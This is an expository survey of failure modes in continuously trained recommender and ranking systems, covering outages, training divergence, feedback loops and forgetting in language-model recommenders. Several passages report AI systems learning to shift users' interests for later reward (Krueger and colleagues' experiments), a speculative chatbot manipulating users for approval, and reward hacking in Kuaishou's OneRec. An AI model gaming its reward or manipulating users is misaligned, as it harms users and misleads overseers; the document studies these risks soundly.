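The split between machine learning faults and other faults is useful for deciding which engineers to hire, but it is weaker evidence of how often models go wrong. A review of postmortems includes only the faults that somebody noticed and wrote up. People soon notice a crashed scheduler, but they may never notice that a model has become 1% less accurate, so machine learning probably causes a larger share of all faults than of recorded ones. The review also counts outages without weighting them by the damage they did. Google's pipelines run on far more machines than most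 companies have, so coordination has more chances to fail.

Sorting outages by cause also hides how they do damage. If Facebook's click stream fails, the cause is an ordinary data fault, but the damage comes from the model learning that nobody clicks. In the Resilience in Action podcast episode *Oversize Coffee Mugs, SLOs, and ML with Todd Underwood*, Underwood gives the example of a fraud detection model that loses two inputs, the customer's history of fraud and whether each transaction succeeded. The model may then predict that there is no fraud.

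Underwood's team of 12 or 13 people looked after thousands of models for hundreds of other teams, so they couldn't know what each model was for. He uses a rule of thumb instead. If a model has trained every day for two years and suddenly gets much worse, the infrastructure may well be to blame. If five other teams' models get worse at the same time, it certainly is. In *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) says it is still unsolved who should handle problems with model quality.

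### An outage that was hard to date

*Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes a real outage with the details changed. It is set at a fictional online shop called YarnIt, which uses machine learning to rank search results and suggest products. No alarm goes off, but an engineer named Gabi receives two messages from colleagues. Customer support has had vague complaints about "weird" search results for several days, and the finance department has noticed that revenue is down but can't tell where.

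Gabi finds that the model's configuration is stable, the model has trained on new data and the serving system reports no errors. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 search queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that the queries have changed. Customers want lighter yarn because of the warm weather, but the shop's best supplier of light yarn is out of almost everything. The model can't recommend products that the shop doesn't have, so it recommends odd ones.

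The model was therefore not at fault, so this is an imperfect example of a model failure. But a broken model could have led to the same two messages, just as late. Underwood concludes that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to notice a problem.

According to Underwood's summary of the talk, even the timeline of the outage was unclear. Comparing two days four weeks apart can show that something changed in between, but not when. Gabi could check the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and five checks would narrow 28 days to one. This works for a sudden break, such as a bad release, but not for a gradual change in the weather, which doesn't start on a particular day. In online training, bad data can also start arriving well before anyone can see its effect, because each update changes the weights only a little.

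Reading customers' queries also puts their privacy at risk. Underwood recommends that engineers have no access to user data by default, and that privacy experts review any emergency access afterwards. Conversations with a chatbot are often more personal than product searches, so investigating a fault in a language model could require more care.

In a talk for the MLOps Community, Underwood calls model quality the only true end-to-end measure of whether training is working, but says measurements of it usually arrive hours or days too late. He recommends looking for faster substitutes. In *SRE for ML*, he lists events worth an alert, such as incomplete data, an unusual distribution in one slice of the data, stalled training, or a model that won't load. An alert on the mix of queries might have warned YarnIt before customers complained.

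### Why an old checkpoint may not be enough

Suppose engineers discover that faulty records have been entering the training data for five days. If they roll back only the served model, the trainer will keep the errors it learned from those records. After a failed cycle, Google's ads platform repeats the training from the last checkpoint. This is the right response to a crashed machine, but if the data is faulty, the trainer will learn the same errors again.

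The engineers therefore have to correct or remove the faulty records, go back to a checkpoint from before the first of them, and retrain from there. If they don't know exactly when the faulty records began, they may choose a checkpoint that is too recent, which leaves some of the errors in the weights, or one that is too old, which forces them to repeat days of good training.

The faulty data may also exist in more than one place. A single result stored by Google's shared input service can serve more than 400 models, and fixing a bug in the computation does not correct the results already stored. Kurian and colleagues describe a search tool that lets engineers find and delete all results that depend on the faulty step, so that other models don't train on them.

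Then the model has to catch up. Underwood says in the *Resilience in Action* interview that an eight-hour outage might take anywhere from 16 to 200 hours to make up. The reason is that new data keeps arriving while the trainer works through the old. If it trains r times as fast as data arrives, a backlog of H hours takes this long to clear:

time to catch up = H / (r − 1)

A trainer that processes data 1.5 times as fast as it arrives needs 16 hours to clear an eight-hour backlog, and one that runs only 1.04 times as fast needs 200 hours. Going back five days creates a backlog of 120 hours, which would take the faster trainer ten days to clear. Meanwhile, users would get predictions from an old snapshot or from a trainer that was still behind.

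More machines can shorten the wait, but Underwood points out that other teams may be using the machines, and that some kinds of training become unstable if they go too fast. When many machines update the same weights, each works from a slightly old copy. If a prediction is too high, two machines may both lower it, making it too low, and then both raise it. If the copies are old enough, the weights swing around the right values and never settle.

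Google (2018) noted in conference slides that old models might not be reusable after engineers have introduced new inputs or labels, and that most teams had nothing to fall back on except another model. A company that kept old checkpoints of a language model would also need a record of which conversations each one had trained on, or it couldn't tell which checkpoint came before the fault.

### How YouTube's ranking model diverged

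Training can also break down when the data is correct. Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, describe this recurring problem in the models that rank a few hundred candidate videos for each YouTube user. Sometimes the training loss jumped and then recovered, usually without lasting harm. At other times it diverged completely. The loss became very large, AUC fell to 0.5 (the score for random guessing), and further training didn't help.

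The cause was a step that was too large for the shape of the loss. Take a loss with a single weight, L = ½αw², where α is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is αw, so a step with learning rate η gives:

w ← (1 − ηα)w

If ηα is greater than 2, the factor in brackets is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than the last. With a curvature of 20, the learning rate therefore has to stay below 0.1. The weight shrinks by a fifth with each step at 0.09 but grows by a fifth at 0.11, which makes the loss 38 times as high after ten steps. Real networks have a different curvature in every direction, but the same limit mostly holds if α is the largest of these curvatures.

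Tang and colleagues believe ranking models are especially likely to exceed this limit. These models train on data in roughly chronological order, and a sudden change in the data can make the loss steeper. They also need a high learning rate to keep adapting. Lowering the rate makes training safer, but the model adapts more slowly to changes in what users are watching.

YouTube's model also predicts several things at once, and all of these prediction tasks share some of the network's layers. Bad predictions on one task can produce a gradient that disturbs the shared layers. The other tasks' predictions then go wrong, and their gradients disturb the layers further. Adding a task or an input feature, normally a way to improve the model, could make it diverge.

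In one run that Tang and colleagues examined, the model was healthy at step 198,700. A hundred steps later the loss had begun to rise, while AUC had fallen only slightly. After another hundred steps the model was useless. By then the gradients in the top shared layer were tiny, because the inputs to its activation functions had reached a range where the functions were almost flat, as happens when every input to a ReLU is negative. With gradients that small, training on new data could not repair the model.

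The engineers tried raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training and sampling from a longer window of data to make changes more gradual. Both helped until the model became more complex.

### Why ordinary clipping failed

The usual remedy is gradient clipping, which is also common in language model training. It shrinks a layer's whole gradient if the gradient's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a threshold. Adaptive gradient clipping, a variant, sets the threshold in proportion to the norm of the layer's weights.

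Neither was sensitive enough for YouTube's model. Suppose a layer has a million weights, each with a gradient of 0.001, so that the norm is 1. If the gradient of one weight jumps a thousandfold, to 1, the norm rises only to 1.41. Clipping with a threshold of 1 would then reduce the gradient by about 30%, leaving that weight's gradient some 700 times its usual size. Ordinary clipping also limits the gradient rather than the change the optimiser makes to the weights, and with AdaGrad, the optimiser YouTube uses, the two can differ greatly.

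Tang and colleagues' replacement, Clippy, checks the planned change to every weight. If r is the update that AdaGrad has computed for a weight w, Clippy multiplies the whole layer's update by:

σ = min(1, smallest value of (0.5|w| + 0.01) / (η|r|) in the layer)

No weight can then change by more than half its own size plus 0.01 in a single step. If a weight of 0.1 is about to move by 0.6, its limit is 0.06, so σ is at most 0.1 and every weight in the layer moves at most a tenth as far as planned. The added 0.01 lets weights move away from zero. At the step where the YouTube model began to diverge, Clippy's factor would have been about a hundred times smaller than those of the two older methods.

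Tang and colleagues compared the methods on YouTube data, using simplified models with six tasks. They also included LAMB, an optimiser that sets the size of each layer's step from the norm of its weights, regardless of the size of the computed update. The third model adds layers that learn how input features combine. The table gives AUC as a percentage for one of the tasks, averaged over three runs.

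| Method | 7.5 million dense parameters | 57 million | 68 million, with added layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| Gradient clipping | 71.68 | 72.07 | 72.27 |
| Adaptive gradient clipping | 71.73 | 72.09 | 72.06 |
| LAMB | 71.56 | 72.01 | 72.05 |
| Clippy | 71.79 | 72.16 | 72.37 |

On the most complex model, Clippy was 0.10 points ahead of ordinary clipping, a difference that the YouTube engineers consider very significant. With Clippy, all three models could be trained at twice the original learning rate. With ordinary clipping, the most complex model diverged at that rate, so some of Clippy's advantage on that model may come from the higher learning rate.

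Tang and colleagues used AUC as an indirect measure of stability because no reliable direct measure exists. They report that Clippy made several of YouTube's ranking models much more stable and that some large ones use it in production, but they don't report how often those models diverged before and after Clippy was added. They also haven't proved that training with Clippy converges.

Their explanation gives some reason to expect similar trouble in a language model that trains continuously on users' reactions, because its data would also keep changing. The risk depends heavily on the learning rate, though, and a developer making small adjustments to a finished model can use a much lower one than YouTube can.

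### Pausing models that cannot continue

A model that can no longer make progress may still occupy expensive chips, so Google's ads platform automatically detects such models and puts them on what Kurian and colleagues call a "training hold". This frees the chips for another model in the queue.

Permanent errors trigger a hold that stays until a person intervenes. These errors include invalid configurations, programs that fail to compile, running out of memory, and numerical overflow, which can happen when a model diverges. The platform also places a hold when training data isn't ready yet, but removes it once the data arrives. After a brief network fault, it restarts from the last checkpoint without placing a hold.

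Kurian and colleagues measured demand for chips over seven days. For every chip in active use, models in the queue were waiting for another 1.03, and models on hold would have needed 2.49. Held models thus accounted for 55% of all demand. This indicates how many chips stalled models could tie up, but Kurian and colleagues don't report a measured saving. The paper's headline figures, an 18% cut in training costs and a 116% gain in speed, come from sharing inputs and from faster embedding tables. The 2.49 also includes both models with permanent errors and models that were only waiting for data, so it doesn't measure how often training diverged.

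The listed triggers could also miss a failure like YouTube's, because a very high loss and an AUC of 0.5 are both valid numbers. Unless a separate quality check stopped it, such a model could keep training and saving useless checkpoints.

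## Ranking models that shape their own training data

A diverged model is easy to recognise from its AUC, but a ranking model can also go wrong while its predictions agree with the clicks in its log, because the log covers only what the model showed. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studied this problem in the system that placed ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

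### Three loops in Bing's ad system

Each choice of ads affected more than the next click. Users who saw too many irrelevant ads could learn to ignore them or move to another search engine. Advertisers compared their costs with their sales and changed their bids. These effects took weeks to become measurable, since a single page hardly changes anyone's opinion of a search engine. Engineers also trained later models on the logged clicks and non-clicks.

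The engineers considered using the predicted click rate of the top ad on a page as a new input for predicting clicks on the second ad. To see whether the two were related, they drew two groups of 2,000 pages from three hours of traffic, one where the model had predicted a click rate below 15% for the top ad and one where it had predicted 15% or more. The table gives the observed click rate on the second ad, first for all pages and then split by the model's predicted click rate for that ad.

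| Estimate for the top ad | All pages | Second ad's estimate low | Second ad's estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, users clicked on the second ad more often when it stood below a strong one, but within each of the other two columns they clicked on it less often. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The likely cause is the search query. People who want to buy something click more on every ad, so both ads do well on the same pages. Among pages with similar second ads, a strong top ad seems to take clicks away from the ad below. But the groups are so small that chance could explain these differences, and some unrecorded cause could reverse them again.

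Bottou and colleagues expected that Bing would probably lose clicks and money by adding the new input, even though it would make the model more accurate. The model would predict fewer clicks for second ads on pages where people want to buy. Some of those ads would then miss the reserve, the minimum score for a place above the search results, and move to the less visible sidebar.

### What randomised choices make it possible to estimate

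The way out is to make some choices at random and record how likely each one was. Suppose ad A has a true click rate of 6% and ad B one of 5%, and the system shows A on a random 5% of impressions and B on the rest. After 10,000 impressions, A has about 30 clicks from 500 showings and B has 475 from 9,500. To estimate what would have happened if the system had always shown A, engineers weight each impression by its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one:

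estimated click rate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ × (new probabilityᵢ / old probabilityᵢ)

Each showing of A gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and each showing of B gets a weight of 0. The estimate is 30 × 20 / 10,000, or 6%, which is correct. Neither the query nor the user's mood influenced the choice of ad, so no hidden cause can explain the difference between A and B. Google used the same arithmetic to correct for the non-clicks it left out of training.

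Because the weight is large, five more clicks on A, which could easily happen by chance, would raise the estimate by one percentage point. If the system had never shown A, no weight could make up for the missing data. Bottou and colleagues leave out the samples with the most extreme weights and calculate how much the omission could have shifted the result.

They tried the method on Bing by multiplying the reserve on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. They used 22 million pages collected over five weeks to estimate what would have happened with different reserves. They also lowered the reserves by about 18% on separate traffic, and the outcomes closely matched the estimates. The randomised pages had slightly more ads above the search results than pages in ordinary traffic, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

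Researchers could use the same data to answer many other questions about reserves without a new experiment, but only about immediate effects. Bing randomised reserves by page, regardless of who was searching, so each user saw a mixture of reserves and nobody experienced months of lower ones. Bottou and colleagues found a way to estimate how advertisers would change their bids in response to a small change in the system, but had not yet extended it to users.

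A chatbot normally picks each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so its logs already contain the kind of randomness that Bing had to add. But the weight of a whole answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. If a new version makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Estimates from old conversations are therefore very noisy unless the two versions are nearly the same.

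### How a better ad disappears

Now suppose that A and B are both new and the system shows each of them 20 times. A gets no clicks, which happens 29% of the time (0.94²⁰), and B gets one, so their observed click rates are 0% and 5%. A system that always shows the ad with the higher estimate will show B every time. B's estimate may fall, but it can't reach zero because B already has a click, while A's stays at zero because A isn't shown again.

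Because of this mistake, the system loses one click per hundred impressions. Progressive validation would not reveal the loss, since B's predicted and observed click rates would both be close to 5%.

Real ranking models are less fragile than this, because a new ad shares features such as its words and its advertiser with older ads. But the gap in the data remains. Anil and colleagues describe a version of it at Google, where the system shouldn't show irrelevant ads, so its training data doesn't contain them. Yet the model has to predict low click rates for those ads to keep them off the page.

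The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items to learn about them. If the system picks one of the two ads at random on 10% of impressions, A gets 5% of all impressions. After 100 more showings, A would have, on average, 6 clicks from 120 showings, or 5%, which is enough to catch up. Those 100 showings take about 2,000 impressions in total.

Once A is ahead, the random choices give B 5% of impressions, which loses 500 clicks per million impressions. The system loses these clicks even for pairs of ads that it would have ranked correctly without exploration. For pairs like A and B, the first ad gets no clicks and the second gets at least one about 19% of the time, so a system without exploration would lose an average of at least 1,900 clicks per million. Exploration is therefore worthwhile here, but it would be much less so if most new ads were bad. With a new ad that has a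 true click rate of 1%, the same random choices would lose 2,000 clicks per million.

Thompson sampling reduces this loss by exploring most among ads whose click rates are most uncertain. For each ad, it draws a random click rate from those plausible given the data so far, then shows the ad with the highest draw. If the system starts by treating all click rates as equally likely, A would win 24% of draws after the first 20 showings of each ad. As data accumulates, the weaker ad wins less often.

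### Measuring what exploration is worth

Companies can measure the losses from exploration more easily than the gains. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of a short-video platform with billions of users, notes that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find no change in engagement or even a loss. One reason is that both groups of users choose from the same videos. If exploration in the test group makes an unknown video popular, the control group can watch it too.

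The Google researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users. Each group of users could see only its own share of the videos, which was proportional to the group's size. In the test group, the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these slots after a set number of positive reactions, and only later reactions counted towards the result.

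Within a week, 58.5% more videos had passed 1,000 such reactions in the test group than in the control group. Over three months, 53.8% more had passed 10 million. The exploration system had evidently found future hits as well as videos for small audiences. The difference also grew with time, because creators in the test group produced more successful videos.

To test whether users benefit from a larger choice, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from each user for four weeks. Hiding more videos caused a larger drop in the number of satisfied daily users, which they predicted from survey answers. They infer that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by increasing the number of videos people can discover. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because hiding videos at random removes established favourites as well as obscure ones.

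A six-week A/B test of a ranking system that used a form of Thompson sampling gives more direct support. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily compared with the normal system, and the number of topics each user reacted to positively increased by 1.25%. Only 0.3% of traffic used the new ranking, so the size of the long-term gain across the whole platform is still uncertain.

### When showing an item changes the user

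So far the true click rates have stayed fixed, and the system has only had to discover them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, consider what happens if each showing also changes the user's interest. They represent interest in an item at time t by a number μₜ, positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. They call interest weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new extremes, and strongly degenerate if it also never comes back:

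weak: lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

strong: lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

Both theorems concern a single user and an item that the system shows infinitely often, and assume that items don't affect one another. Weak degeneracy occurs if interest above some level always has a chance of rising and interest below it always has a chance of falling (the first theorem also requires a technical continuity condition). Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each change in interest is limited in size and extreme interest becomes more extreme by at least some fixed amount on average.

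The first theorem is weaker than it may seem, because an interest that wanders up and down purely at random satisfies its conditions. The second derives runaway interests from the assumption that strong likes and dislikes reinforce themselves, but it can't show whether that assumption holds for real people. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that treating users and items as independent contradicts collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from those of similar people. Jiang and colleagues list this independence assumption among their limitations.

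Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at a time, for 5,000 rounds. The chance of a click is the logistic function of the user's interest in the item. Each item has its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01, which a click adds to the user's interest and a non-click subtracts. For an item with a δ of 0.01 and an interest of 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. At an interest of −1, it falls by the same amount. The paper says that interest in every item keeps moving away from zero, but by its formula this happens only if δ is positive. If δ is negative, clicks reduce interest and non-clicks raise it, so interest tends back towards zero.

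They compared five recommenders. The user's interests drifted fastest with a recommender that was given every δ and always showed the five items with the highest values. The second fastest was given the user's exact current interests, followed by Thompson sampling and a method that favours items it has rarely shown. Showing items at random produced the slowest drift. The fastest and slowest recommenders did not learn from the user's clicks, so in this simulation a system can change its user's interests without online training.

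Adding a little exploratory noise to the choices of the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up drift, because the noise helped it find items with a larger δ. More noise slowed the drift again. For the recommenders that explored, a steady supply of new items was more effective at slowing drift, since the system no longer had to show the same ones repeatedly. Exploration that rescues a good ad could therefore also find the items that change users most.

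### Hidden incentives to change users

A model that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. Ordinary training mostly does not encourage the second, because the gradient from each example carries no information about how users will behave later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe this kind of incentive to change users as hidden, and look for changes in training that would lead a model to act on it.

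The main test is a simple game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A program trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate. Cooperation represents changing users now to get better results later, so it counts as a failure.

Programs trained the ordinary way almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, and the programs often failed. A copy that had happened to cooperate earlier collected higher rewards, so the selection step copied it, even though no copy was being trained for future reward. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures. A different algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs without selection,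 so selection isn't the only possible cause.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender. When it placed an article at the top for a user, users of that type always became more interested in similar articles, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, above 60%, recommenders trained this way had caused larger changes than those trained without it.

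Krueger and colleagues built these changes into the simulation, so it provides no evidence that real news readers respond this way. It does support their narrower claim that changing the training procedure can change behaviour even if the measure of success stays the same. They also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked well in most settings of the game but did not solve the problem in the news simulation.

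Live A/B tests involve similar selection. Engineers who keep whichever version has the most engagement after several weeks may favour one that has changed its users, even if every version was trained only to predict the next click. Tests on an old log can't favour a version for changing users, because the people in the log have already acted. A chatbot that learns from users' approval might likewise gain approval by manipulating them.

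### The audit of Twitter's timeline

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order. The study compared two sets of tweets for the same person and did not assign people to different timelines.

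Twitter's ranking relied on predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. The table shows how the tweets it selected differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the ratings for chronological tweets.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Political partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political group | +0.24 |
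| Reader's feelings about the opposing group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier. But readers wanted the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological timeline, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

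Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same 20 or so tweets by how much each reader wanted to see them. The result was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Asking people what they want may thus replace one problem with another, though the result could have been better with more tweets to choose from.

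The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and people don't normally rate every tweet they read. The bigger uncertainty is whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with a 2023 experiment in which Guess and colleagues measured how Facebook's and Instagram's ranking affected hostility between political groups. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

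Both findings can be true. A tweet may make someone think worse of the other side for a moment without changing that person's general attitude. The Facebook and Instagram experiment also couldn't measure how ranking affects what everybody posts. If people learn that angry posts get more attention, even a chronological feed will become angrier. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

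### What weekly batch training would change

The extra anger in Twitter's timeline probably comes mostly from the model's objective, which is to predict replies and retweets. A model trained only once a week on that objective would probably also favour angry tweets. The effects of the objective and the data can't be completely separated in the audit, since Twitter's model had presumably learned from reactions to tweets that earlier versions had selected. But re-ranking the same tweets by a different objective produced a less angry timeline without any new training.

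Ad A disappears because the model's own choices determine its training data, and this would also happen with weekly training. Next week's log would contain no showings of A, just as the next minute's would not. Su and colleagues write that new versions of most industrial recommendation models are deployed only once or a few times a day, and users still hardly ever saw a great many of the videos on their platform.

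Update speed affects how much data the system has when it first acts on an estimate. If the system showed each ad 1,000 times before its first update, the chance of A's observed click rate being below 5% would fall from 29% to about 8%. A fast system can get the same protection by exploring longer before it drops an ad. Weekly training also delays corrections. Exploration might collect enough clicks on A to correct the estimate within an hour, but the model wouldn't use them until its next training run.

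A model that updates every minute goes through about 10,000 rounds of showing items and learning from the responses in a week. If each round makes the previous round's error slightly worse, the model could be far off before engineers have a week of results to look at. But each round contains much less data than a weekly update, so 10,000 small updates need not change the model more than one large one.

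None of these studies varied the update speed of a model serving real users, so the size of this effect is unknown. The closest result comes from the game that Krueger and colleagues designed, where more frequent selection caused more failures. Selection there meant replacing weak copies with strong ones, so its frequency corresponds more closely to the pace of a real platform's A/B tests than to the minutes between updates.

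## Language models inside recommender systems, and what they forget

Kuaishou and YouTube now run recommenders in which a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, generates the videos or ads to show instead of scoring a list of candidates. Like older ranking models, these systems keep training on users' behaviour. But they rely much more on dense parameters than those models do, so they give some idea of what frequent updates might do to a chatbot.

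### How a video becomes three tokens

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, but Kuaishou has billions of videos and keeps gaining more. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains how the company describes each video with three tokens, called its semantic ID. A model condenses the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five of its frames into lists of numbers, and learns to give similar lists to videos that appeal to the same users.

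A clustering program then sorts all the videos into 8,192 groups, and the number of a video's group becomes its first token. The program subtracts the group's centre from the video's numbers and clusters what is left to get the second token, then repeats this for the third. The first token gives a rough location, and the other two refine it. Suppose a single number, 7.46, described a video. The nearest centre might be 7, which leaves 0.46. In the second round the nearest centre might be 0.5, which leaves −0.04, and in the third it might be −0.05. The three centres add up to 7.45, which is close to the original number.

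OneRec generates a three-token semantic ID from a user's history, one token at a time, and a lookup turns the ID into a video. Three tokens allow about 550 billion combinations, so most don't correspond to any video.

A new video gets its tokens from its content, so the model can recommend it before anyone has clicked on it. In a test from *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which describes a later Kuaishou model, 34% of the target items did not appear in the training data, but only 12% of the target token combinations were new. Semantic IDs therefore remove one reason to update a model every minute.

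### What Kuaishou trains live and what it prepares beforehand

OneRec first pretrains on logs of what users watched, at about 18 billion examples a day. The version with 0.9 billion parameters converges after about 100 billion examples, less than six days' worth. It then trains online on live data, where it keeps learning to predict the videos that users watched, leaving out the half of sessions with the shortest playing time. At the same time, it uses reinforcement learning for a random 1% of those users. A separate copy of the model suggests 512 videos for each user, a reward model estimates how much the user would like each one, and training makes the ones it rates higher more likely to be suggested. The trainer sends this copy new parameters every 1,000 steps, but the engineers don't report how often they update the copies that serve users.

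In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, OneRec alone did about as well as Kuaishou's existing multi-stage system. When a reward model picked the best of OneRec's suggestions, users spent 0.54% more time in the main app and 1.24% more in a lighter version, and Kuaishou considers a 0.1% increase significant.

A higher reward also did not always bring a similar gain in time spent in the app. In a separate experiment, the engineers rewarded the model only for the predicted chance that a user would view a video. Generating the training suggestions with the current model instead of the pretrained one raised this prediction by 5.6%, but time in the app by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed the difference to slight reward hacking.

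OneReason uses a full language model. Its 8-billion-parameter version starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and can write out its reasoning about a user's interests before it names an item. Running the model while a user waits would be too slow and expensive, so every day or every hour Kuaishou gathers recent behaviour, runs the latest OneReason checkpoint and stores its recommendations. When a user opens the app, OneRec generates more candidates in real time, and a ranking model scores both sets together. Kuaishou also converts OneReason's output into an embedding and gives it to OneRec as an extra input.

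Kuaishou periodically continues pretraining OneReason on newly added items, mixed with a sample of general text to limit forgetting, and fine-tunes it every day on that day's user logs. This large model is therefore updated about as often as Yandex's ads model, while the smaller OneRec learns from a live stream of data.

The engineers tested OneReason for ten days on 5% of traffic in part of the app's advertising for local services. Revenue rose by 4.5% when they used its picks directly, by 4.6% when they fed its output to OneRec, and by 8.2% when they did both. Impressions rose by 10.3% in the combined version, so if both figures cover the same ads, each impression earned about 2% less. The control group kept the old system, so the test doesn't measure how much the daily updates contributed. Kuaishou has since put a similar model into its push notifications. *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues,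 2026) describes this model, which generates the accompanying text as well as the semantic ID.

### General ability after training on recommendations

Kuaishou's engineers also checked how much general ability OneReason had lost. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond) and two of mathematics. For comparison, they applied LC-Rec, an older method, to the same Qwen3-8B using only recommendation and caption data.

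| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 72.4 | 56.1 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| OneReason, with reasoning | 72.1 | 54.0 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 66.3 | 39.9 | 83.8 | 93.0 |
| OneReason, without reasoning | 59.6 | 37.9 | 91.4 | 94.3 |
| LC-Rec | 9.7 | 17.2 | 41.8 | 14.0 |

With reasoning on, OneReason lost very little. Its largest drop, on GPQA-Diamond, amounts to four of the 198 questions. With reasoning off, it lost nearly seven points on MMLU-Pro but improved in mathematics.

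LC-Rec lost most of its general ability. Its GPQA-Diamond score is below the 25% that random guessing would get on four-option questions, probably because it often failed to answer in the required form. OneReason's training data includes general text, a remedy called replay, but replay has to continue during later fine-tuning. When the engineers applied LC-Rec's narrow fine-tuning to OneReason's own pretrained checkpoint, the resulting model scored only 39.7% on MMLU-Pro.

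The scores come from the general version of OneReason, before Kuaishou adapted it to local-services ads and began fine-tuning it every day, so they don't measure how months of daily updates affect the model. The engineers list more stable incremental learning, without a loss of general ability, as future work.

### YouTube's PLUM

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that selects candidate videos at YouTube. It starts from a version of Google's Gemini that uses 900 million of its roughly 4.2 billion parameters for each token. The model is further pretrained on watch histories and video descriptions, then continuously fine-tuned on a mixture of the newest data and older data.

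PLUM trains on about 250 million examples a day, while the older model, which keeps most of its parameters in embedding tables, needs several billion. PLUM's larger network takes more computation per example, but its total is still less than 55% of the older model's. He et al. don't report how often new weights reach users, so we can't tell whether PLUM is updated more often than OneReason. Both companies mix older or more general data into the new data.

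YouTube tested PLUM by adding its suggestions to the existing pool and comparing the result with adding the same number of extra suggestions from the older model. PLUM increased views by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts.

The engineers also had to keep the tokens' meanings stable. Embeddings learned from users' behaviour change as videos become more or less popular, so semantic IDs based on them would have to be recalculated often, and the language model would then need retraining. YouTube instead uses behaviour only to teach the tokeniser which features of a video's content matter. This constraint on continuous training is new, because an ordinary ranking model can change one video's embedding without redefining a vocabulary.

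Forgetting language may not hurt PLUM much. In a test of predicting which videos users would watch the next day, the version that started from Gemini included the right video in its top ten 28% of the time, compared with 27% for a version that started from random weights and had the same further training. The PLUM paper describes tracking the loss of general language ability during pretraining but gives no figures for it.

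### Why one update affects other inputs

After a logistic regression update on input A, with learning rate η and prediction error p_A − y_A, the score of another input B changes by:

change in B's score = −η (p_A − y_A)(x_A · x_B)

The last factor is the dot product of A and B, which multiplies each feature of A by the same feature of B and adds up the results. If two ads have no features in common, it is zero, and an update to A's score leaves B's unchanged. This is why ByteDance's Monolith can send out only the embeddings that have changed. Inside a transformer, however, an input is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and hardly any are exactly zero. If A's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with B is 0.3, an update that raises A's score by 0.10 also raises B's by 0.03, whether or not that makes B's score more accurate.

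Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that every weight in a standard feed-forward layer helps to process every token, so changing one can alter the model's behaviour on any future input. If the training data is varied, many of these side effects cancel or get corrected. If it is narrow, they can add up until the model loses abilities it had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The dense layers of a ranking model also share weights, but they are trained on the platform's whole range of traffic every day. A chatbot trained only on the current day's complaints would get no practice at the things it already did well.

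Semantic IDs also make updates spread further. If a platform had a billion videos, each of the 8,192 possible first tokens would be shared by about 120,000 videos on average, and an update to one token's embedding could affect every video that shares it.

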